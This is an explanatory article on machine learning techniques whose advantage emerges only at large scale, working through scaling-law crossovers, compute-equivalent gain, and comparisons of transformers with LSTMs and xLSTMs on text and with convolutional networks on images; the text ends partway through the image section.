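# Machine learning techniques whose advantage appeared only at large scale

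## What does it mean for a technique to win only at large scale?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Researchers constantly propose new techniques for building and training these networks. They test most of these techniques on small networks and datasets first, because a full-size trial costs too much, and drop the ones that do not seem to help.

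Some techniques that looked ordinary in small trials, or worse than their rivals, later became standard in the largest systems. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which began to displace an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), in 2017. People make similar claims about image recognition, the choice of training data and ways of prompting a finished model. Measurements support some of these claims better than others, and people who say that a method "won only at scale" do not always mean the same thing.

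### How small is a small experiment?

The adjustable values in a network are its *parameters*, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens it reads in training is the usual measure of its data. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, repeats this over a large and varied body of text and produces a base model. Developers turn the base model into a product in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

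*Loss* is the average error of a model's predictions. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model with a loss of 5.3 is about as unsure as if it were choosing blindly among 200 equally likely tokens; with a loss of 1.9, it is as if it were choosing among about seven. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds later. Many comparisons of techniques still use loss because researchers can measure it even on models too weak to do anything useful.

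*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, uses the standard estimate for it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a decade's worth of language-model techniques. Many of the tests used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. By the estimate above, one such run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

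The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI training, is that of Grok 4, which it estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is roughly 300 billion times the compute of the 3.6-million-parameter test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. Not all strong models need that much compute. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, including later training stages.

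Companies test at many sizes in between. The news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic considers such experiments essential before a long and costly pretraining run. Companies also have to choose the *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples each update uses). To find the best combination of learning rate and batch size for models of 19 million and 151 million parameters, Xiao tried eleven learning rates at each of seven batch sizes, which took at least 77 training runs per model. Nobody can afford 77 runs of a frontier model, and a company may have money for only one, so it has to use smaller models to choose the settings.

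### Scaling laws

Reasoning from small runs to large ones depends on a regularity in the loss. If researchers train a family of models on growing budgets and keep the best loss at each budget, the results usually lie close to a curve of this form:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

Researchers call such a fitted curve a *scaling law*. L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. It depends on the data, not the model, so two methods that learn from the same text should share it. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for their web text. The remainder, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The coefficient a is the reducible loss at one unit of compute, so its value depends on the unit. The *scaling exponent* α determines how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by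 10^(−α).

These exponents are small. The best transformers in the same experiments had an exponent of 0.093, so a tenfold increase in budget removed about 19% of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.05, it would remove 11%. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with steepness α. One method can beat another by having a lower line or a steeper one. A test at a single small scale measures the line's height at one point but not its slope.

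### Four patterns

Suppose researchers compare a new method with an older one over a wide range of budgets. The new method's advantage may stay constant, or it may change in one of four ways.

| Pattern | At small scale | As scale grows | Error of someone who trusts the small test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | The new method is behind | It catches up and overtakes | Rejects the better method |
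| Growing gain | The new method is ahead | Its lead widens | Picks the right method, underrates it |
| Threshold effect | No measurable benefit | A clear benefit above some scale | Dismisses the method as useless |
| Fading gain | The new method is ahead | Its lead shrinks or reverses | Overrates the method |

"Won only at scale" literally describes crossovers and threshold effects. People also use it for growing gains, because there too a method with modest early results now dominates. Technical vocabulary makes these cases easy to conflate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, applies "scale-dependent" to innovations with "small (or negative) benefits at small compute scales" that grow with compute, which covers both crossovers and growing gains. The difference matters for *small-scale screening*, the practice of deciding which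 methods matter from small tests, because those tests detect growing gains but miss crossovers.

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's lead over the LSTM was a growing gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, offers candidates for two other patterns. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may have a threshold, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, though the *Notes* call the evidence inconclusive. Filtering poor text out of the training data may be a fading gain, since it helps on a small budget, but on a large enough one it may be best not to filter at all. A fading gain that ends in a reversal has the same two curves as a crossover, and the name depends only on which method is newer.

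Small experiments often cannot show which pattern is present. Xiao compared two rules for the learning rate: keeping it the same for every model, and lowering it in proportion to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token). Up to a width of 1,024, the results were nearly identical, with the constant rate perhaps slightly better. Above that width, the second rule did better, by a margin that grew with width. Someone who had tested only the narrow models could not have known whether the rules would show a crossover, a threshold effect, or no difference.

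### Where two curves cross

The scaling law makes it possible to calculate where a crossover falls. Let the old method follow E + a·C^(−α) and the new one E + b·C^(−β), with the same floor E. Let b be larger than a, so that the new method starts out worse, and β larger than α, so that it improves faster. At the crossing the two losses are equal, and E cancels:

a·C^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by C^β and dividing by a gives C^(β−α) = b/a, and hence the crossing point:

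C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

In this example, C is compute as a multiple of what the small test used, so the test is at C = 1. The old method has a = 4 and α = 0.05, and the new one has b = 5 and β = 0.07. In the test, the new method's reducible loss is 5, which is 25% higher than the old method's 4, and most researchers would drop it. Its reducible loss is still 19% higher with ten times the compute and 9% higher with a thousand times. The two methods are equal at 1.25^50, or about 70,000, times the test's compute, and the new method is better beyond that.

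A small change in β moves the crossing a long way. With β = 0.08 it falls to 1.25^33.3, about 1,700 times the test's compute, and with β = 0.06 it rises to 1.25^100, about five billion times. If the test took 10^17 FLOPs, exponents of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 would put the crossing at 1.7 × 10^20, 7 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The lowest of these budgets is about ten times GPT-1's training compute, and the highest equals Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1,700 in four to five years and by a factor of 70,000, the one for β = 0.07, in seven.

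Small runs distinguish these cases poorly. Over a tenfold increase in compute, curves with β = 0.07 and β = 0.08 diverge by only about 2% of the reducible loss. The crossing point is sensitive to such small differences because its formula has an exponent with the difference between the two β values in the denominator. An error of 0.001 in β moves the crossing from 70,000 times the test compute to 41,000 or 126,000 times. The crossing also depends on the starting gap. If the new method were 20% behind instead of 25%, it would fall to about 9,000 times the test compute.

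Xiao compared a standard training recipe for transformers with one that added three changes: a different activation function (the non-linear step between layers), a stronger pull of the parameters towards zero, and a rescaling of the gradients, which direct each update to the parameters. The modified recipe did better in small runs. Xiao fitted a scaling law to five models of each kind, none of which used more than 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the fitted curves crossed between 4 and 5 × 10^21. When he trained larger models, the standard recipe overtook the modified one between 2 and 3 × 10^20, at less than a tenth of the predicted compute. He calls the fitting naive, and points out that OpenAI reported accurate forecasts for GPT-4 over a thousandfold range and more, using methods it did not fully disclose.

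### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into a saving of compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old one. Gundlach and colleagues, building on a 2023 framework by Davidson and others, define it as a function of scale, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). A value of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one, and a value below 1 means it needs more.

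For two scaling laws with the same floor, the definition requires that

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α. Taking the root of order β and solving for f leads to

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

Compute drops out of the right-hand side only if the exponents are equal, making 1 − α/β zero. The gain is then the same at every scale. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI describes this case as a parallel shift of the whole curve towards less compute, whereas a change of slope makes the horizontal distance between the curves vary. Forethought notes that a constant gain needs measuring only once, at the cheapest scale, if one could somehow know beforehand that it was constant.

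In the worked example f(1) is 0.041, so the new method needs 24 times the compute to match the old one's result in the small test. Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing a 25% deficit in reducible loss takes this much more. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles f, which reaches 1 at the crossing and about 15 at a billion times the compute of the test.

The formula holds only while both methods follow power laws. If the old method stops improving, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, and the gain has no finite value. The gain can also vary with scale even if the exponents stay the same. The first widely used scaling laws, published in 2020, led developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that parameters and tokens should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute savings from this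 correction first shrink and then grow as training budgets rise, reaching a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

A gain is also always relative to a particular rival. The same paper considers a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. It assumes that this design halves the compute an ordinary transformer needs at every scale. The gain over ordinary transformers then stays at a factor of 2, but the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the models keep getting larger.

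Extrapolated gains, like extrapolated crossings, are sensitive to the fitted exponents. From runs that used at most a few times 10^17 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues project a combined gain over LSTMs of 3,360 times at the 2023 compute budget. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value, the projected gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the work, called an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale held under every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, so it is much more reliable than any single estimate of the gain's size.

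## Did transformers beat LSTMs only at large scale?

On text, transformers beat LSTMs even in very small experiments, and their lead widened with compute. People often cite the transformer's success as proof that some techniques win only at scale, but these results fit a growing advantage better. On speech, LSTMs led among small models, and researchers projected that transformers would overtake them at larger sizes. The gap probably widened because the two designs store information about earlier tokens differently.

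### How each design uses earlier tokens

An LSTM is a *recurrent* network: it processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, c, whose length never changes. At each token, the network combines the new token with its own previous output to calculate three *gates*, which are lists of values between 0 and 1, and a list z of candidate content. It then updates the memory, entry by entry:

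new c = f × old c + i × z

The forget gate f sets the fraction of each old entry that remains, and the input gate i sets how much new content is added. The output gate o controls how strongly each entry affects the output, h = o × tanh(c), where tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network predicts the next token from h. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant with i = 1 − f, which makes each updated entry a weighted average of its old value and the new content.

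Everything the network retains about earlier tokens has to fit into c and h, which stay the same size whether it has read ten tokens or ten thousand. Stored content also fades unless the gates preserve it. If the forget gate for an entry stays at 0.99, 37% of the content remains after 100 tokens, but less than 0.01% remains after 1,000. The network can learn to keep the gate very close to 1 for something important, but that entry then can't store anything else.

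A transformer keeps separate information about every earlier token. In each attention layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position t, the layer compares its query q with the key k of each token up to that point. Each comparison produces a score, and the layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values v:

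output at t = Σ w(s) × v(s), with w(s) proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d)

Here s runs over all positions up to t, and d is the length of a key. If a name from 900 tokens ago matters now, the layer can put nearly all the weight on it, and none of the tokens in between will have overwritten it. This requires extra computation, because a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, while the LSTM's work grows only in proportion to n.

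The LSTM's disadvantage should be greater in long texts, where the same small memory has to cover more material. It should also be greater in large models. A small model mostly learns which words tend to follow one another at close range, which takes only a short memory. A larger model can also learn connections between distant parts of a text, so limited memory hurts its performance more.

Transformers have a second advantage that FLOP counts do not capture. The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can process all positions at once. An LSTM must finish step 499 before it can start step 500, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Danieli and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons transformers were adopted so quickly. Even if two designs were equally good per FLOP, developers would prefer the one that lets them use more FLOPs in a month. Comparisons at equal compute,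 including most of those below, therefore understate the practical benefit of switching to transformers.

### Translation, text and speech, 2017 to 2021

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. GPT-1 did not appear until 2018, so the transformer had a clear advantage before anyone had trained a large language model in today's sense. The factor of 61 probably overstates what attention contributed, because training methods also improved in the three years between the two systems.

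*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the source of the first widely used scaling laws, contains a more direct test. It compared LSTMs and transformers that were trained on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and had equal numbers of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens and positions. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a stretch but fell behind on later ones.

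One would expect this pattern from a fixed memory. The same paper also has evidence that larger transformers gain more from each additional piece of context. Within a stretch of text, a transformer's loss falls as a power law in the token's position, and it falls faster in larger models. The LSTMs were weak at using this additional context, though neither design had a clear advantage on the first few tokens.

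Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters, but such models can use different amounts of compute. They also tested transformers that reuse parameters. These did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ones using the same number of FLOPs. The ranking of two designs can therefore depend on whether researchers hold parameters or compute fixed.

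In speech, the LSTM was better among smaller models, but the transformer improved faster with compute. For *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both designs at Amazon to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. They chose a suitable ratio of width to depth for each design. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. To halve that loss, an LSTM needed 63.5 times the compute and a transformer 33.7 times. Both curves approached the same floor, which supports the assumption that the irreducible loss depends on the data rather than the model.

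Droppo and Elibol concluded that the transformer would eventually be more efficient if these trends continued, so the crossover in speech is only a projection. The exponents differ by 0.03, so each tenfold increase in compute improves the transformer's reducible loss relative to the LSTM's by about 7%, and even a modest LSTM lead could last over a wide range of budgets. The LSTM may have done better because the next tenth of a second of sound depends mostly on the sound immediately before it. The experiments measured only prediction error, and reducing that error may not improve speech recognition by the same amount.

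It is less clear whether LSTMs had a similar advantage in language modelling on small datasets. Much of the older research used small text datasets, which networks can easily memorize. Ho and colleagues gathered published results on three such benchmarks, Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles, from 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones. They estimated that using a transformer typically lowered the reducible loss by 4.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 7.0%). They also note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, but their evidence for this is the speech study. Their data include models of very different sizes, so the 4.6% average doesn't show which design was better for a small model trained on little text.

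### Experiments on small language models

The most detailed comparison for text is by Gundlach and colleagues, first published in November 2025 and since revised. They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one component of a system with an older alternative and measure how much worse the system performs. Starting from the transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they calculated how much more compute the model needed with each older component to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

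| Newer component | Older alternative | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of the network | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
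| Best of three learning-rate schedules | The other two | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying even these modest figures together overstates the progress. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by undoing four of the improvements at once. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They explain that undoing one improvement alone may do extra harm because the rest of the model does not suit the older design, just as a Model T engine would probably perform even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

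The LSTM comparison came next. The team trained transformers and LSTMs at eight widths, from 32 to 256 numbers per token, which gave transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOPs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. (A loss of 4.4 corresponds to a blind choice among about 80 tokens.)

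These two gaps make it possible to work out roughly how much more slowly the LSTM improves. With a floor of 1.9, going from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4 reduces the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5. At the transformer's exponent of 0.093, this takes about 27 times the compute:

(3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 27

To match the transformer, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute at the start of the range and 29 times as much at the end. The transformer's compute grows 27-fold over that range, so the LSTM's must grow about 100-fold (27 × 29/7.9) for the same improvement. That implies an exponent of just under 0.07 for the LSTM.

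Old and modern transformers, by contrast, had nearly equal exponents. The refinements after 2017 shifted the curve by a roughly constant factor, and so did the choice of optimizer. These results show that the method does not find a change of slope in every comparison. The steeper slope, and so the growing gain, arose in the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Dividing the gap of 7.9 by the 1.33 from later refinements leaves a factor of about six for that step.

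A researcher who had run only the smallest of these experiments would still have chosen the transformer, because a nearly eightfold saving is far larger than any in the table of ablations. But the researcher would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales, since it more than tripled within the range the team could measure.

### How much of a decade's progress came from the transformer?

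Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. That estimate came from a statistical analysis of published results. Ho and colleagues took a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and let the effective value of both grow with the year of publication:

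L = A/(N·e^(n·t))^α + B/(D·e^(m·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and n and m are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants. The formula has no term for a minimum loss, because the data did not allow a good estimate of one. If a 2022 model beat a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference counted as the effect of better methods. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months.

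The figure of 22,000 comes from compounding such a rate over the whole period. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Their 95% interval for the halving time is also very wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months compounds to a gain of less than 200 times, and one of 4.5 months to more than 16 million times.

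Gundlach and colleagues took the opposite approach, combining the gains from individual innovations to reach their projected gain of 3,360 times for 2023. Two innovations whose value depends on scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

Gains from separate innovations multiply, so the 88% is a share of the logarithm of the total gain, not of the gain itself. The natural logarithm of 3,360 is 8.12, and 88% of that is about 7.1, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 1,260. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of 1.33 for later transformer refinements and the 2 that the team assumed for mixture-of-experts designs. Dividing the 1,260 by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction leaves a factor of about 340 for the change of architecture.

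The older estimate of 22,000 is still between six and seven times the new total of 3,360. Better training data and better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, could account for much of the difference, but the team didn't include them in the total. In the studies it reviewed, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and an inefficient tokenizer could raise training costs by 68%. However, the interval around the older estimate is so wide that many totals would be compatible with it, so rough agreement with 22,000 is little evidence for the new accounting.

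The two studies also seem to disagree about the transformer itself. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 times to them, but that appears to be Hernandez and Brown's translation result.) The formula behind the 7.2 gives transformers a fixed percentage reduction in loss and the same exponents as every other design, so it cannot represent a gain that grows with scale. Its estimate hardly changes between budgets of 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPs. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results about equally well, so the published record alone was not enough to choose between the two accounts.

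### Why the reference method matters

In the projection by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of an unchanged transformer design over the LSTM rises by 63% a year as budgets grow, while its gain over older transformers stays constant. The figure of 63% follows from the exponents. Let α be the LSTM's exponent and β the transformer's. To match a transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the transformer's gain is proportional to

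C^(β/α − 1)

With β = 0.093 and α close to 0.07, the power is about 0.33, so the gain grows roughly with the cube root of compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the largest training budgets grow 4.2-fold a year. Since 4.2^0.33 is about 1.6, the gain would grow by around 60% a year.

This complicates any estimate that assumes methods improve steadily over time. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers introduced new methods while companies raised their budgets, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the two are hard to separate. Some of the progress that seems to come from many inventions may come from the transformer, introduced in 2017, becoming more valuable as budgets grew. Under that reading, someone restricted to small budgets gained much less from the decade. In an earlier version of their work, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the total gain at 10^18 FLOPs was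 only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would predict for hardware over ten years.

### Weak points in the estimate

The evidence for the direction of the effect is better than the evidence for its size, which is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. In the speech study, the exponents were 0.197 and 0.167, so the transformer's gain grows only with the 0.18th power of compute. If the text experiments had produced the same ratio of exponents, the gain would grow from 7.9 at 10^15 FLOPs to about 150 at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. With a power of 0.33, it would grow to roughly 1,750, close to the 1,680 that the accounting implies before the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. Exponents for sound and text need not match, but the speech study is one of the few other measurements of how LSTMs scale.

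Other studies offer only partial checks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and others that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOPs. The earlier version of their projection gave about 91 times for 2017, so the projection may be somewhat high. They also cite a translation study by Bansal and others, which found little difference in how quickly transformers and mixed LSTM–transformer systems improved with more data. That study measured returns to data, and its mixed systems still had transformer parts, so it does not contradict a difference in returns to compute. Still, not all studies find that architectures change scaling exponents.

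The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because all the main runs used a single layer. This was a sensible choice at the widths tested, because two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest size. The rule that Droppo and Elibol found for speech, one layer per 256 units of width, also gives one layer at these widths. But the same rule gives ten layers for an LSTM ten times as wide. The extrapolation assumes that a curve measured on one-layer networks describes the best LSTM anyone could build with 100,000 times the compute.

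Two details of the training setup have opposite effects on the comparison. The models learned from sequences of only 128 tokens, which should favour the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that its weakness was on later tokens. But the training algorithm traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, so the network had little direct training in carrying information further. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

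Another concern is that the team gave both designs the same number of trials to find a good learning rate but searched the other settings less thoroughly. One of those settings was *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. The best LSTMs before the transformer used it, but here a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. At the LSTM's estimated exponent, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take roughly seven times as much compute, which is nearly as large as the gap between the LSTM and the transformer at small scale.

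Gundlach and colleagues found and corrected this problem, but others could remain. They admit that better settings might shrink the gap or even change the slope. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Their transformer exponent agrees with those from other laboratories, but there is no comparable set of results for checking their LSTM exponent.

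The differences between versions also show that the total is fragile. In the earlier version, the LSTM was 6.28 times behind at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times behind at 4.4, and the projected total for 2023 was 6,930. In the current version, both measured gaps are larger, yet the projected total is less than half as large. In both versions, most of the gain comes from the two scale-dependent changes, which account for 89% of its logarithm in the earlier version and 88% in the current one.

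### Was recurrence at fault, or the old LSTM?

All these comparisons use LSTMs much like those of the 2010s. Since then, researchers have built recurrent networks that compete with transformers at billions of parameters, so carrying a memory from step to step may not be what held LSTMs back.

*M²RNN* (2026) acknowledges that LSTMs and similar recurrent networks do much worse than transformers at language modelling, but attributes most of the gap to their small memories. In a traditional design, every entry of the memory can influence every other entry at the next step, which requires a square table of parameters. A memory of 1,000 numbers needs a table of one million parameters, and a memory of 10,000 numbers needs 100 million. Large tables also don't fit in a GPU's fastest memory. Newer recurrent designs store a grid of numbers instead of a list, which holds far more for the same number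 of parameters.

The xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, uses such a grid and allows parallel training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The compute budgets ranged from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the largest exceeds the one to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. At every budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

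When Beck and colleagues plotted the best model for each compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line relating loss to size. An xLSTM was about as good as a transformer with the same number of parameters. It won because it used less compute to handle context, which left enough for a larger model. The standard estimate of compute, six times parameters times tokens, would not have shown this because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is where the two designs differ most. Beck and colleagues counted this work explicitly.

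This advantage depends on the length of the context. Most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and others used 2,048 and 16,384. As sequences became longer, the best transformer for a given compute budget became considerably smaller, because attention used more of the compute, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed. Long contexts were a weakness of the old LSTM, but the xLSTM uses less compute on them than a transformer does, at least when models are compared by average loss.

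A different project tackled the slow training of the traditional LSTM. Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, treat the memory states at all positions as the unknowns in one large system of equations. If h(t) is the state after token t, x(t) is the token and F is the network's update rule, the system consists of one equation for each position:

h(t) − F(h(t−1), x(t)) = 0

Their program uses Newton's method. It guesses all the states at once, solves a linear approximation of the equations around that guess, and repeats from the improved guess. Because the linear system has a chain structure, a GPU can solve it in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For 1,024 tokens, that means about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Three repetitions were enough for the networks they tested, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step calculation.

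With this method, Danieli and colleagues trained adapted versions of the LSTM and of a close relative, the GRU, at 7 billion parameters. Both predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. The team had to simplify how memory entries influence one another to make the parallel calculation practical. That simplification probably also avoids the quadratic growth in parameters that *M²RNN* describes, so the two explanations are compatible. However, the method performs extra arithmetic to save time, so similar quality at similar size does not establish similar quality per FLOP.

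The transformer's gain over the LSTM of the 2010s grows with compute, but its compute-equivalent gain over the xLSTM is below 1 at every budget that Beck and colleagues tested. The work by Danieli and colleagues suggests that even a fairly traditional recurrent network can match a transformer's quality at a large size once the obstacle to training it is gone.

The xLSTM comparison also has limits. Three of its five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, have positions at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM training code. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and used all of their parameters for every token. Beck and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models and hybrids of attention and recurrence to future work. They also did not test whether the xLSTM can retrieve a detail from much earlier in a long text, a task on which a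 fixed-size memory could fail even when the average loss is low. Their largest run used about one six-thousandth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, so any claim that the xLSTM would keep its lead at the frontier is also an extrapolation.

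## Why did transformers lose to convolutional networks on smaller image datasets?

Transformers led on text even in tiny experiments, but they started out behind on images. In 2020, vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks, the older design for images, after pretraining on about a million images, but better after pretraining on 300 million. This is the clearest published crossover in dataset size, but it depended heavily on the training recipe. Better recipes soon removed most of the transformers' deficit on the small dataset, and convolutional networks later matched them on billions of images. The evidence that transformers have a lasting advantage on images is therefore weak.

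### How each design processes an image

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A typical filter covers 3 × 3 pixels. At each position (x, y), the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by a set of weights w and adds up the results:

output(x, y) = Σ w(i, j) × input(x + i, y + j), with i and j from −1 to 1

One filter might give a high output at vertical edges, another at patches of green. A filter for a colour image has 27 weights, nine for each colour, however large the image is. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger shapes.

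The formula contains two assumptions about images. Because i and j stay small, each output depends only on neighbouring pixels. Because w is the same at every position, a filter that detects an eye in one corner also detects it everywhere else. Researchers call built-in assumptions like these *inductive bias*.

A vision transformer (ViT) has very little of this built in. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each made up of 768 numbers. The network turns each patch into a token and adds a *position embedding*, a learned list of numbers for that place in the image. Attention layers then compare every patch with every other patch.

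When training starts, the position embeddings don't indicate which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn this from examples, along with the fact that an object stays the same when it moves. If a cat moves 16 pixels to the right, its parts are paired with different position embeddings. If it moves 8 pixels, the contents of all the patches it covers change.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and examined what it had learned. After training, neighbouring image patches had similar position embeddings. Some attention heads in the first layers put most of their weight on nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others covered most of the image. The ViT had to learn this local pattern from training images, whereas a convolutional network has it built in.

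### Where the order reversed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet-1k, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on ImageNet-1k and measured how often its top prediction was correct on test images. They compared the ViTs with ResNets, the standard convolutional design of the time, from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019). The table gives the accuracies in percent, with the largest ResNet in the third column.

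| Pretraining data | Images | ResNet, 928M parameters | ViT-Base, 86M | ViT-Large, 307M | ViT-Huge, 632M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 81.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 87.5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

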